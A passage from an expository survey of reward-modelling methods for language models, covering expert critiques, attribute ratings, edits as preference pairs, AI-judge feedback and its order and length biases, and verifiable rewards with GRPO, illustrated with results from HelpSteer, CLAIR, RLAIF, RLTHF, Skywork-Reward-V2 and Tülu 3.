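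Writing problems or critiques is often a better use of an expert's time than comparing outputs. An accountant who spends an hour comparing two tax returns produces at most one bit of information about one pair. If the accountant writes a tax problem and its solution, a developer can use the solution to check every answer the policy gives to that problem. A written critique is also more informative than a choice. "The second return claims the same expense twice" identifies the error directly, whereas a reward model trained on preference labels must learn it from many other pairs.

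*LegalRewardBench* (2026) shows how a reference answer can replace a lawyer's comparison of responses. General-purpose reward models did poorly on its test of legal preferences, so the researchers built about 39,000 legal training pairs, most of them from exam questions. They collected legal questions with authoritative answers, sampled six responses to each from two models, and had GPT-5.2 score the responses against the reference.

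A reference answer can expose a wrong conclusion, but if two responses both reach the right one, it may give no reason to prefer either. Experts also can't write a reference solution for tact. Developers who have experts write reference answers instead of comparing responses get more from each hour of expert time, but they still need another way to rank good answers.

### Spending expert attention on a few outputs

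Even well-paid experts can't judge the hundreds of thousands of answers that a policy produces during reinforcement learning. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tests ways to get more from a small amount of expert feedback. A weaker language model, the proxy, scores the policy's answers during training. At intervals, the expert scores some new answers and writes critiques of them, the researchers update the proxy to match, and training continues.

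The "expert" was a stronger model standing in for a person. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 supervised Qwen3 8B as it learned to write short stories. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 supervised Claude Haiku 4.5 on plans for AI safety experiments. The researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took roughly 100,000 expert judgments, and used the result as a ceiling:

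performance gap recovered = (final score − starting score) ÷ (ceiling − starting score)

| How the proxy learned from the expert | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't; the expert only showed when to stop training | 8% | 39% |
| Grading criteria based on the expert's critiques, added to its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
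| Fine-tuning on the expert's critiques and scores | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Fine-tuning clearly worked best. Adding criteria to the prompt helped with the stories but did no better than the unaided proxy on the plans. Each set of criteria was based on only about ten critiques, and most of the expert's judgments were used to choose between prompts and detect over-optimization.

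The critiques seem to have mattered more than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy for the stories on scores alone, the policy began to over-optimize within 200 steps of every update. Training on critiques alone worked as well as training on both. But reasoning may explain part of the difference, because the proxies trained on critiques wrote out their reasoning before scoring, while the one trained on scores alone produced only a number. The study didn't test preference labels.

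Ye and Benton also tested whether it helps to choose which answers the expert critiques. When they put a few critiques in the proxy's prompt, picking the answers on which the proxy's scores varied most, or differed most from the expert's, worked no better than picking at random. This is some evidence against active learning here, although each prompt held so few critiques that chance may have hidden a benefit.

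Even the efficient versions would take a lot of human experts' time. The smallest fine-tuning run on stories began with 3,000 expert judgments and needed 1,500 more at each update. If each judgment took an hour, as GDPval's comparisons did, the first batch would take one person nearly a year and a half of full-time work. Stories should take less time to judge than professional projects, but experiment plans might not.

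The researchers tested only two tasks, with one or two runs per method. The same expert model gave the feedback and judged the final results, so any bias it had would have counted as quality. They were trying to reduce the high cost of expert judgment, and assumed that the expert could judge the answers well.

That assumption is weakest for near-ties. When Claude Opus 4.1 scored the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. If those errors follow a bell curve, the model will rank two stories in the wrong order about 6% of the time when their true scores are 10 points apart, and about 38% of the time when they are 2 points apart.

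## Attribute ratings and edits in place of pairwise choice

A rater who can't say which of two good answers is better can often say what is wrong with each. A preference label doesn't record that knowledge. Developers can collect it by asking for attribute ratings, in which the rater scores each answer separately on named qualities such as correctness and clarity. They can also ask the rater to edit an answer to improve it, so that the new version and the original form a pair.

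### A tied pair under both formats

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A is complete, including a warning that hot water shrinks wool, but slightly muddled. Answer B is perfectly clear but leaves out the warning. A rater scores them from 0 to 4, and an editor then adds the warning to B:

| Answer | Completeness | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 7 |
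| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| B with the warning added | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If the two qualities matter equally, A and B are tied and a forced choice between them is random, but the ratings still record how they differ on each quality.

Ratings also change what training does with a tie. A reward model trained on ratings predicts each score, and its loss is the squared error:

loss = average of (predicted score − rater's score)² over the attributes

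If the model predicts 4 for the completeness of both answers, its error is 0 on A and 1 on B, so training corrects only B's score. Once the predictions match the ratings, the loss is zero and the two totals stay equal. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a single preference label decided by chance would keep pushing the scores apart.

The edit creates a pair of versions of B that differ by one sentence, so the reward model has little else to learn from. If a one-point improvement equals one unit on the Bradley-Terry scale, raters would prefer the edited version 73% of the time. But no rater needs to compare the two, because the editor already knows which version is meant to be better.

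Neither attribute ratings nor edits help when the rater misses an error. A rater who doesn't know that hot water shrinks wool would give B full marks, prefer it to A and see nothing to edit.

### The HelpSteer ratings

Developers usually train on comparisons and treat ratings as extra information, according to Lambert. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the main public exception. For the first dataset, described in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 annotators scored 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

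The researchers used attribute ratings because they worried that a bare choice doesn't show what made an answer helpful, so a model might learn to favour length instead. They weren't trying to address near-ties. Ratings also scale better, since nine answers to a prompt need nine sets of ratings, while comparing every pair would take 36 judgments.

The other four attributes explained 73% of the variation in helpfulness scores. The rest could come from noise or from qualities the list left out, such as tact.

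For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings for 10,681 prompts with two answers each, using at least three annotators per answer instead of one. They tested reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known winners. Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2, 73.9% after training on Anthropic's comparisons from 2022, and 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer. Since the comparisons produced a score between those from the two sets of ratings, data quality evidently mattered more than format.

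One clear advantage of ratings is that a developer can use them to find out whether two tied answers are both excellent or both poor. A helpfulness score of 4 is supposed to mean the same thing for every prompt, whereas Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful only relative to other answers to the same prompt.

### Ratings and choices on the same answers

After rating the two answers to each HelpSteer2 prompt, NVIDIA's annotators also compared them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used these choices in *HelpSteer2-Preference* for what they describe as the first comparison of ratings and pairwise choices on matched data. Annotators picked the better answer and marked their preference as one of three strengths. They could reject both answers if neither was valid, but they couldn't call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at minor differences.

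They then trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in several ways:

| Training data and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings, all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings, helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Choices, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Choices, with a margin for strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then choices with the multiplied loss | 93.7 |

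The multiplied loss gives a "much better" label three times the weight of a "slightly better" one. With that loss, choices did about as well as ratings. The remaining difference of 0.3 points is smaller than the benchmark's sampling error of roughly half a point. The researchers also used the same benchmark to pick their best training runs.

The last row suggests that ratings and direct choices contain different information. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the choices in the second stage with pairs built from the ratings, and the result averaged 92.9, no better than using the ratings alone. So the direct choices seem to have added information that the ratings lacked, though the gain of less than a point could be partly luck.

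A likely explanation is that a five-point scale is too coarse for close pairs. As the researchers point out, two answers can both deserve a 3 even if one is preferable. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. This is good evidence against replacing choices with ratings when both answers are good.

However, the annotation guidelines weaken this evidence because they required annotators to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. Some of the consistent preferences may therefore be ties that this rule turned into preferences for the shorter answer. The researchers also excluded the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, so the experiment doesn't show whether choices on the closest pairs were useful.

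Annotators also wrote reasons for their choices, but these didn't help the reward model. A model trained to write a reason before choosing scored 88.1, while one trained to give only the choice scored 90.0. Ye and Benton later found written critiques much more useful than scores, but their critiques came from a language model and assessed one answer at a time. NVIDIA's written reasons covered only about 6,600 pairs and followed no fixed format.

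These results are from 2024 and involve models that are now old. NVIDIA has continued to use comparisons. For HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025, Wang and colleagues used the same multiplied loss to train their conventional reward models on pairwise choices.

### Scales that drift

A harsh rater who takes a point off every answer doesn't change how two answers compare, because both lose the same amount. But if different people rate the two answers, that point looks like a difference in quality.

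For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by having each annotator rate both answers to a prompt, one after the other. Even so, the first round of helpfulness ratings had a weighted kappa of only 0.465. Writing clearer guidelines, adding checks and removing unreliable annotators helped raise it to 0.706. Dropping the answers that annotators still rated very differently raised it to 0.791.

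Some of this improvement is artificial, because the team kept only the three ratings that agreed most. The filtering was also expensive, since NVIDIA and its contractor discarded about half of all the annotations, but a later test suggests it was worthwhile. In HelpSteer2-Preference, restoring pairs with wide disagreement lowered the best reward model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using every annotator's label lowered it to 92.3.

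Under the guidelines, annotators also rated how confident they were in their correctness scores, with an option for claims they couldn't verify. This helps with answers that get equal scores, which may really be equal if the raters were confident but may need an expert's review if they were unsure.

### Attributes that overlap

Five ratings that rise and fall together contain much less than five times the information of one. In the first HelpSteer dataset, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.85. In HelpSteer2, whose answers came mostly from stronger models, it was 0.94, so the two scores shared about 89% of their variation.

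Coherence ratings overlapped less with helpfulness because they barely distinguished between answers, which averaged 3.64 out of 4. Annotators also agreed poorly on coherence, with a final kappa of 0.43, partly because agreement is hard to measure when nearly every score is high.

This probably explains why training on all five attributes was no better than training on helpfulness alone. Developers with better models risk the same problem, because any attribute rated on a fixed scale stops being useful once most answers get full marks.

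### Weights that nobody chose

A policy in training needs one reward, so developers have to combine the attributes. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA used this formula:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The researchers chose the weights that best separated winners from losers on RewardBench. If we treat completeness as correctness and clarity as coherence, and assume the two wine-stain answers are equally helpful overall, A now beats B by 0.35. That ranking came from the mix of pairs in the benchmark, not from a judgment the rater made, and a different benchmark could have reversed it.

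Using the helpfulness rating alone avoids the problem, because the annotator has already weighed the qualities against one another. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) instead uses different combinations of HelpSteer2's attributes as targets and tests how well models can steer towards each one. This suits pairs where people want different things, such as a short answer or a detailed one. But someone still has to specify the target, and the best weights may change from prompt to prompt, which is one reason to write rubrics.

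### Edits as preference pairs

For Llama 3, Meta let annotators choose between two answers and then edit the chosen one or tell the model how to improve it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Each ranking gives three pairs, one of which compares two versions of a good answer.

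In principle, an edit could make a near-tied pair useful for training by adding a third answer that is clearly better than both. Meta doesn't seem to have used edits this way, because it discarded samples in which the first two answers were similar.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argued in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) that two separately written answers differ in many irrelevant ways, so a label doesn't show which difference mattered. Their method, contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR), has a stronger model make small improvements to an answer from the model being trained. The revision becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one.

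To make CLAIR pairs, GPT-4 Turbo revised answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Training on 32,000 of these pairs, with a loss designed for them, raised the Llama model's score on a difficult benchmark by 7.65 points and closed 45% of its gap to GPT-4 Turbo. CLAIR pairs also worked better than pairs that set GPT-4 Turbo's own answers against Llama's. That comparison is the most relevant here because both datasets relied on the stronger model, but only the CLAIR pairs kept the differences between answers small. It doesn't show what would happen if the model being trained were already as good as the best available editor.

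### Learning from slight improvements

The theory of learning from edits predates today's language models. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), Shivaswamy and Joachims studied a system that repeatedly proposes an answer and receives a slightly better one from the user. The user doesn't have to supply the best answer or put a number on the improvement.

In their simplest algorithm, an answer's quality is a weighted sum of its features, and each edit updates the weights:

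new weights = old weights + features of the edited answer − features of the original

Adding the warning to the wine-stain answer would raise the weight on completeness and leave the weight on clarity unchanged. If each edit closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the proposed answer and the best possible one, the system's average shortfall from the best answers after *T* edits is at most proportional to 1/(α√T).

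Slight improvements are therefore enough, but the system needs more of them. If edits close a tenth of the gap instead of all of it, the system needs 100 times as many to get the same guarantee. Edits that fall short of the required improvement add a separate error term, which doesn't shrink with more data if the failures continue. An editor who can't see how to improve a flawed answer causes this kind of failure. If the answer is already the best possible, leaving it unchanged adds no such error.

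### What human editors found to fix

Human edits take a lot of work to collect. For *HelpSteer3*, the largest of these efforts, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 annotators. Three to five people wrote feedback on each answer, usually 50 to 250 words, and a separate group edited answers to follow it. The final data has feedback on 81,642 answers but edits of only 14,461.

The researchers excluded answers that most annotators called "perfectly helpful", because editors couldn't meaningfully improve them. They also excluded answers rated not helpful, which needed a complete rewrite. Editing therefore worked best on answers of middling quality, and a better policy will produce fewer of those. The excluded answers don't account for the whole gap between the two totals, so we can't tell how quickly the number of answers suitable for editing would fall.

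An edit isn't always an improvement either. In early batches, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they disliked. These edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, perhaps because deleting text is easier than writing it. NVIDIA had the tasks redone and used the bad edits as rejected examples.

Edits can also introduce a surface cue. Edited coding answers were about 35% longer than the originals, probably because editors added comments and handled more cases. A reward model trained to prefer the edited versions could learn to favour long code. In the other categories, the average length changed by less than 100 characters.

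NVIDIA used the data to train one model that writes feedback and another that edits answers. At first, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback described clear faults. Copying imitates human edits well because most words in an edited answer come from the original. Reinforcement learning that rewarded good edits over bad or missing ones stopped the copying.

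The two models raised the score of NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter chat model on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 85.0 to 87.0. Editing without feedback gave 84.5, which suggests that editing needs feedback to help, although the margins of error overlap. In a small human test of a version that generated many drafts and edits, annotators preferred its answer to the original model's on 16 prompts, preferred the original on 7 and called 21 about the same. Thirteen of the 16 wins were slight, so even this process mostly produced close pairs. A split of 16 to 7 or wider would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

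In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained reward models on professional writers' edits of prose by language models. Their best model picked the preferred text 74% of the time on a benchmark of 4,729 writing judgments, where most general language models did little better than chance. Skilled editors can evidently find many faults in fluent prose that general models miss.

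They then used the reward model to choose among several revisions of a draft. Nine experienced writers agreed with its choices 66% of the time overall and 72% of the time when its scores were more than a point apart. Training on edits taught the reward model something about good writing, but its choices were less reliable when the scores were close.

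## AI feedback in place of human labels

Skilled raters and editors are slow and expensive, so many developers use a language model to compare the answers instead. We call that model the judge and call its labels or scores AI feedback.

### From two answers to a soft label

The judge model reads the prompt, both answers and written instructions. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used principles as the instructions, one of which was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The input ends just before the judge would name its choice. The developer then takes the probabilities that the judge gives to the two choices and rescales them to add up to 1.

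Judges often favour an answer because of where it appears. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, therefore asked about each pair twice, in opposite orders, and averaged the results:

label = ½ × [P(A preferred, with A shown first) + P(A preferred, with B shown first)]

This average is a soft label, and the reward model trains on it as it would on the share of human raters who chose A. Suppose A is better by 0.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale:

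| Judge's biases | P(A preferred), A first | P(A preferred), B first | Soft label for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 point for the first answer | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| The same, plus 0.5 for the longer answer, B | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Averaging over both orders almost removes the order bias, because each answer benefits from it once. It doesn't reduce the length bias, because B is longer in both orders.

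Training on an AI judge's label of 0.54 moves the reward model toward a gap of about 0.16 between the two outputs' scores, whereas a single human label would keep pushing the scores apart. This works only if the judge's probabilities match how often it is right. Bai and colleagues found that their judge's probabilities did so reasonably well, and that training on them gave much better results than training only on the judge's choice.

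"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports that when a language model judging two responses reasoned in writing first, it usually gave a probability close to 0 or 1. Limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60% produced better results. A 60% label corresponds to a gap of only 0.41 between the two reward scores, so the reward model learned to score the responses fairly close together even when the judge was most confident.

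### Less noise, but the same bias every time

If a developer turns off random sampling, an AI judge should give the same label whenever it sees the same pair in the same order. This removes the noise from a rater changing their mind, but repeating the question then adds no information.

With sampling turned on, an AI judge produces different reasoning each time it compares the same two outputs. Lee and colleagues averaged 16 sampled judgments per pair and found that agreement with human choices fell from 78.0% without sampling to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the amount of randomness. Averaging four judgments worked about as well as averaging 16, so more sampling would not cancel out the remaining errors.

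Some biases cancel out across human raters because the raters differ, but a single AI judge's biases affect the whole dataset. Suppose human raters favor longer answers by half a point. A longer answer that is 0.2 points worse than its rival then gets about 57% of their labels. If an AI judge has the same bias and the developer records only its more likely choice, the longer answer wins every time. Soft labels, which record the judge's probability for each answer, avoid this exaggeration but still contain the half-point bias.

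### Why developers turned to AI feedback

Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* to train a harmless assistant. A model first criticised and revised its own answers according to written principles, then learned to imitate the revisions. It then wrote pairs of answers, and a judge model chose the less harmful one using a principle picked at random from 16. Anthropic trained the reward model on 182,831 of these AI labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness.

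Bai and colleagues gave four reasons for the work: to use AI to help supervise other AI, to stop the assistant from evading difficult questions, to make its training goals easier to inspect, and to change those goals without collecting new human labels. They didn't list unresolved comparisons as a reason. The closest they came was a concern that people might be unable to supervise systems that exceed human abilities.

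Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. But a change in instructions confounded the comparison between AI and human labels. The evaluators had been told to prefer the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless, while the people who supplied the older training labels had not. Human labels collected under the new rule might have narrowed the gap.

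Lee and colleagues at Google were mainly interested in cost and scale. They estimated that labeling a comparison cost $0.06 with GPT-4 at 2023 prices and $0.67 with a human annotator, excluding the cost of training annotators or setting up the AI judge. They also wanted to compare AI and human labels directly, which Anthropic hadn't done.

For summaries, evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred each trained policy half the time. The results for helpful conversation were similar. In the harmlessness task, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels and 76% after training on human labels.

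In this study, near-ties caused a problem only in the evaluation, where many answers were equally safe and therefore hard to rank. The researchers had evaluators rate each answer separately instead.

### Order and length on close pairs

The order of the answers matters most when the answers are close. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small models compare school reading passages for ease of understanding and student essays for quality. Human ratings supplied the true gap between each pair of texts. The researchers then swapped the order and checked whether the judge still chose the same text. Two of the models show the pattern:

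| Judge and texts | Same choice, closest quarter of pairs | Same choice, most distant quarter | First text favoured when the choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, passages | 66% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, essays | 62% | 84% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, passages | 57% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B, essays | 78% | 95% | 86% |

GPT-5.4-mini tended to prefer the passage shown first when comparing passages, but the essay shown second when comparing essays, so a developer can't correct for order with one fixed adjustment. It is safer to ask the model about each pair in both orders, and the pair can then count as a tie if its choice changes.

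Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs do little harm when the goal is to rank many texts. Across their 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the accuracy of the final ranking correlated at 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs but only 0.25 with consistency on close ones. They conclude that a judge that gets distant pairs right but uses length to decide close ones is much better than one with the opposite strengths.

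That advice is sensible for a leaderboard of very different models, but much less so for training a good policy, because most of the policy's answers are close in quality and errors among the best ones matter most. The researchers expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve.

The evidence about length is less direct. In Google's experiment, summaries averaged 132 characters before reinforcement learning, 164 after training on AI labels and 161 after training on human labels. The AI labels therefore seem to have rewarded length about as much as the human labels did, although some of the extra text may have been useful. Adjusting for length lowered the win rates over the starting model to 59% for AI labels and 61% for human labels. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) introduces a benchmark that can test judges' sensitivity to length, style and order separately.

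A judge can avoid order bias by scoring one answer at a time, but its scores may then not separate good answers well. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that such scores cluster near the top of the scale, often tie and change between attempts. Lee and colleagues used a finer score, an average of the numbers from 1 to 10 weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. When they used this score directly as the reward, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those produced with a reward model trained on the same small judge's comparisons.

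The choice of judge also matters more for ambiguous cases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested how accurately 60 combinations of models, prompts and settings classified single answers. Switching models changed accuracy by an average of 1.2 percentage points overall, but by 12.7 points on ambiguous items. The label on an ambiguous item may therefore depend heavily on which judge the developer picked.

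### Errors that raters may miss

AI judges could be most useful when one answer contains an error that ordinary raters can't find. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether judges can find such errors, using 350 pairs of responses to difficult questions with known answers. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers paired a correct response with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both, the judge couldn't rely on differences between models' styles. A judge got no credit if it changed its choice when the two responses were swapped.

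Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report these scores, including the best of their own reward models:

| Judge or reward model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 59.8% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.4% | 83.3% | 74.8% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 86.2% |
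| Skywork-Reward-V2, best version | 79.9% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 85.7% | 83.4% |

Longer reasoning helped a lot with logic puzzles and code, where a judge can work through the answer, and less with questions that require knowledge. The models are old and the coding set has only 42 pairs, but the improvement is large. A better judge can resolve these pairs even when a poor one can't, so they aren't near-ties.

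Tan and colleagues argue that crowdworkers would struggle with such pairs and might choose the longer or more plausible response. That seems likely, but the scores measure how well judges match an answer key, not how they compare with crowdworkers.

There is also no good evidence yet that AI judges agree with experts where ordinary raters don't. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work, chose its AI judge by comparing three models' scores with those of legal experts, but included no ordinary raters. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), which uses Brazilian examinations for judicial posts, four language models ranked 23 models almost identically, and at least two of the four were among the models ranked. Their agreement could reflect accuracy or shared biases, and ranking whole models is easier than choosing between two close answers. In *Beyond Correctness*, general models judging creative writing agreed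 with trained annotators only slightly more often than chance.

### Sending likely mistakes to people

Developers can have an AI model label most pairs and people label the rest. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first have GPT-4o label every pair. They then train a reward model on those labels and calculate how much higher it scores the chosen answer than the rejected one in each pair. They keep the label if the chosen answer scores far higher, and reverse it if the rejected answer does. People label some of the other pairs on which the reward model and GPT-4o seem to disagree.

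The researchers train the next reward model on the more trustworthy AI labels and on the human labels, which they repeat four times to give them more weight. They then look for mistakes again. They do this work on a quarter of each dataset and use the final reward model to label the rest.

With human labels for 6% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With 7% of a set of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers also trained policies with DPO on the relabelled data, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared them with the model before DPO:

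| Source of the labels | Win rate, Anthropic data | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with the same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing which pairs to send to people clearly helped in this test, but the human labels had been altered. Xu and colleagues took the labels already in the datasets and reversed 25% of those in Anthropic's data and 20% of those for the summaries to match a reward model's predictions. This would have removed much of the disagreement that makes close pairs hard. An accuracy of 89.6% would be surprising on the original labels, because Anthropic's own researchers had often disagreed with its crowdworkers.

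The experiment therefore shows that the method can find a judge's mistakes when people give reliable answers, but not that people can settle near-ties. The researchers thought it inefficient to ask people about pairs in the middle of the range, where they expected GPT-4o's labels to be only slightly better than chance.

### Human checks in Skywork-Reward-V2

At Skywork AI, Liu and colleagues combined human and AI labels on a much larger scale, gathering 40 million public preference pairs and keeping 26 million. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, annotators checked the labels on some pairs, and language models labelled others using similar human-checked pairs as examples. After each of eight rounds, the team looked for more pairs like those its reward model had ranked incorrectly or with low confidence.

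The second stage used no human labour. If the latest reward model agreed with a pair's existing label, the label could stay. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, helped decide which pairs to keep.

Smaller experiments tested what each kind of label added. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, the team varied the help that annotators received:

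| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting reward model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict checking procedure | 74.2 |

People who only read the two answers added little more than the language models had. Most of the improvement came when they could look up facts and have code run. This is good evidence that many labels were unhelpful because raters missed differences they could have found with the right tools, not because the answers were truly tied. It also makes human and AI feedback harder to separate, because the best human labels relied on AI assistance.

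Skywork's finished reward models seem less sensitive to style. On pairs where style favoured the wrong answer, the best version was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for an earlier model with 70 billion parameters. It did less well on the ties section of RewardBench 2, where a reward model should score several correct answers about equally and all of them above the wrong ones. It scored 83.9 there, while the top model on that section scored 90.6, although Skywork's model had a higher overall average.

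### Whether judges inherit raters' limits

A common objection to AI feedback is that developers train AI judges on human preferences, so the judges are likely to repeat the raters' mistakes. The similar growth in summary length supports this, as does the finding in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that judges favour flattery more than people do.

Training on preference labels can't fully explain how the AI judges behaved, because Google's judges had no reinforcement learning before the experiment and Anthropic mostly used a judge trained only to predict text. The judges may have learned similar preferences from human writing.

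Supporters of AI feedback reply that written principles and reasoning give the judge information that a human choice alone does not. The evidence for detailed instructions is mixed. In Google's tests, detailed instructions raised agreement with human choices by 1.3 points on summaries and 0.7 on harmlessness, but lowered it by 0.2 on helpfulness. The 2026 study of judge designs found that longer prompts made judges stricter but left their accuracy about the same.

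The case for having the judge reason is stronger. With short instructions, reasoning raised agreement with people by 1.2 to 1.4 points on all three of Google's tasks. o3-mini also gained 11 points on JudgeBench when it reasoned for longer, and JudgeBench scores can show whether a judge notices what people miss, which agreement with people can't. More reasoning doesn't always help. The study of judge designs found no overall loss from reducing it, though judges were already about 96.5% accurate on that test, which left little room for improvement.

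If two answers are equally good, an AI judge can't reason its way to a better one. A written rule can still settle the choice, as when Anthropic told evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two harmless answers. The labels then become consistent, and the policy learns the preference written into the rule. If a developer tells the judge to break ties in favour of the shorter answer, the policy will probably learn to give shorter answers, whether or not users like them better.

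## Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check an answer, so no human rater or AI judge has to form an opinion of it. The program can compare the final number in a maths answer with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a policy on the results of such checks.

### One group of eight answers

The policy answers the same question several times, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. GRPO, the algorithm that rescales scores within each prompt, then calculates an advantage for each answer:

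advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The advantages depend on how many answers pass:

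| Answers that pass, out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none pass | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none fail |

A long solution that ends with the wrong number fails the program's check, even if it looks flawless to a rater. RLVR therefore handles one kind of unresolved comparison well, where one answer contains an error that raters miss.

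A checker that looks only at the final answer cannot rank two correct solutions. It gives a clear solution and a rambling one the same reward. This is harmless if correctness is all that matters, but the reward does not train the policy to write the clearer solution.

The signal also disappears when every answer passes or every answer fails, because all the rewards then equal the mean. With eight answers per question, this happens less than 1% of the time if the policy is right half the time, 66% if it is right 95% of the time, and 92% if it is right 99% of the time. Doubling the group to 16 answers lowers the last two figures only to 44% and 85%.

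So a better policy weakens this signal too, much as it makes preference pairs harder to rank. But this is simpler to fix, because developers can look for harder questions with known answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA measured the difficulty of each finance question before deciding whether to use it for supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

Developers can also discard groups with identical rewards and sample new ones. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) did this when training on a finer-grained reward. The researchers didn't do it with a pass-or-fail reward, because discarding these groups would have hidden the training stall they wanted to show.

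### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) coined the name RLVR in *Tülu 3*, the Allen Institute for AI's open training recipe. They kept the usual RLHF objective, including its KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for any other. They described the method as a simpler form of earlier work, some of which had already used answer checks to improve models' maths.

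Their training set had about 30,000 prompts. Half were maths problems, and half were instructions with a constraint that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. RLVR came last, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO on preference pairs labelled by AI. The table shows average benchmark scores after each stage:

| Model size | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
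|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 70 billion | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 405 billion | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

Preference training produced most of the improvement. RLVR mainly helped on the skills it targeted. It raised the smallest model's score on school maths problems from 84.3% to 87.6%, but left the 70-billion-parameter model at 93.5%, which the researchers thought was close to the limit of that test.

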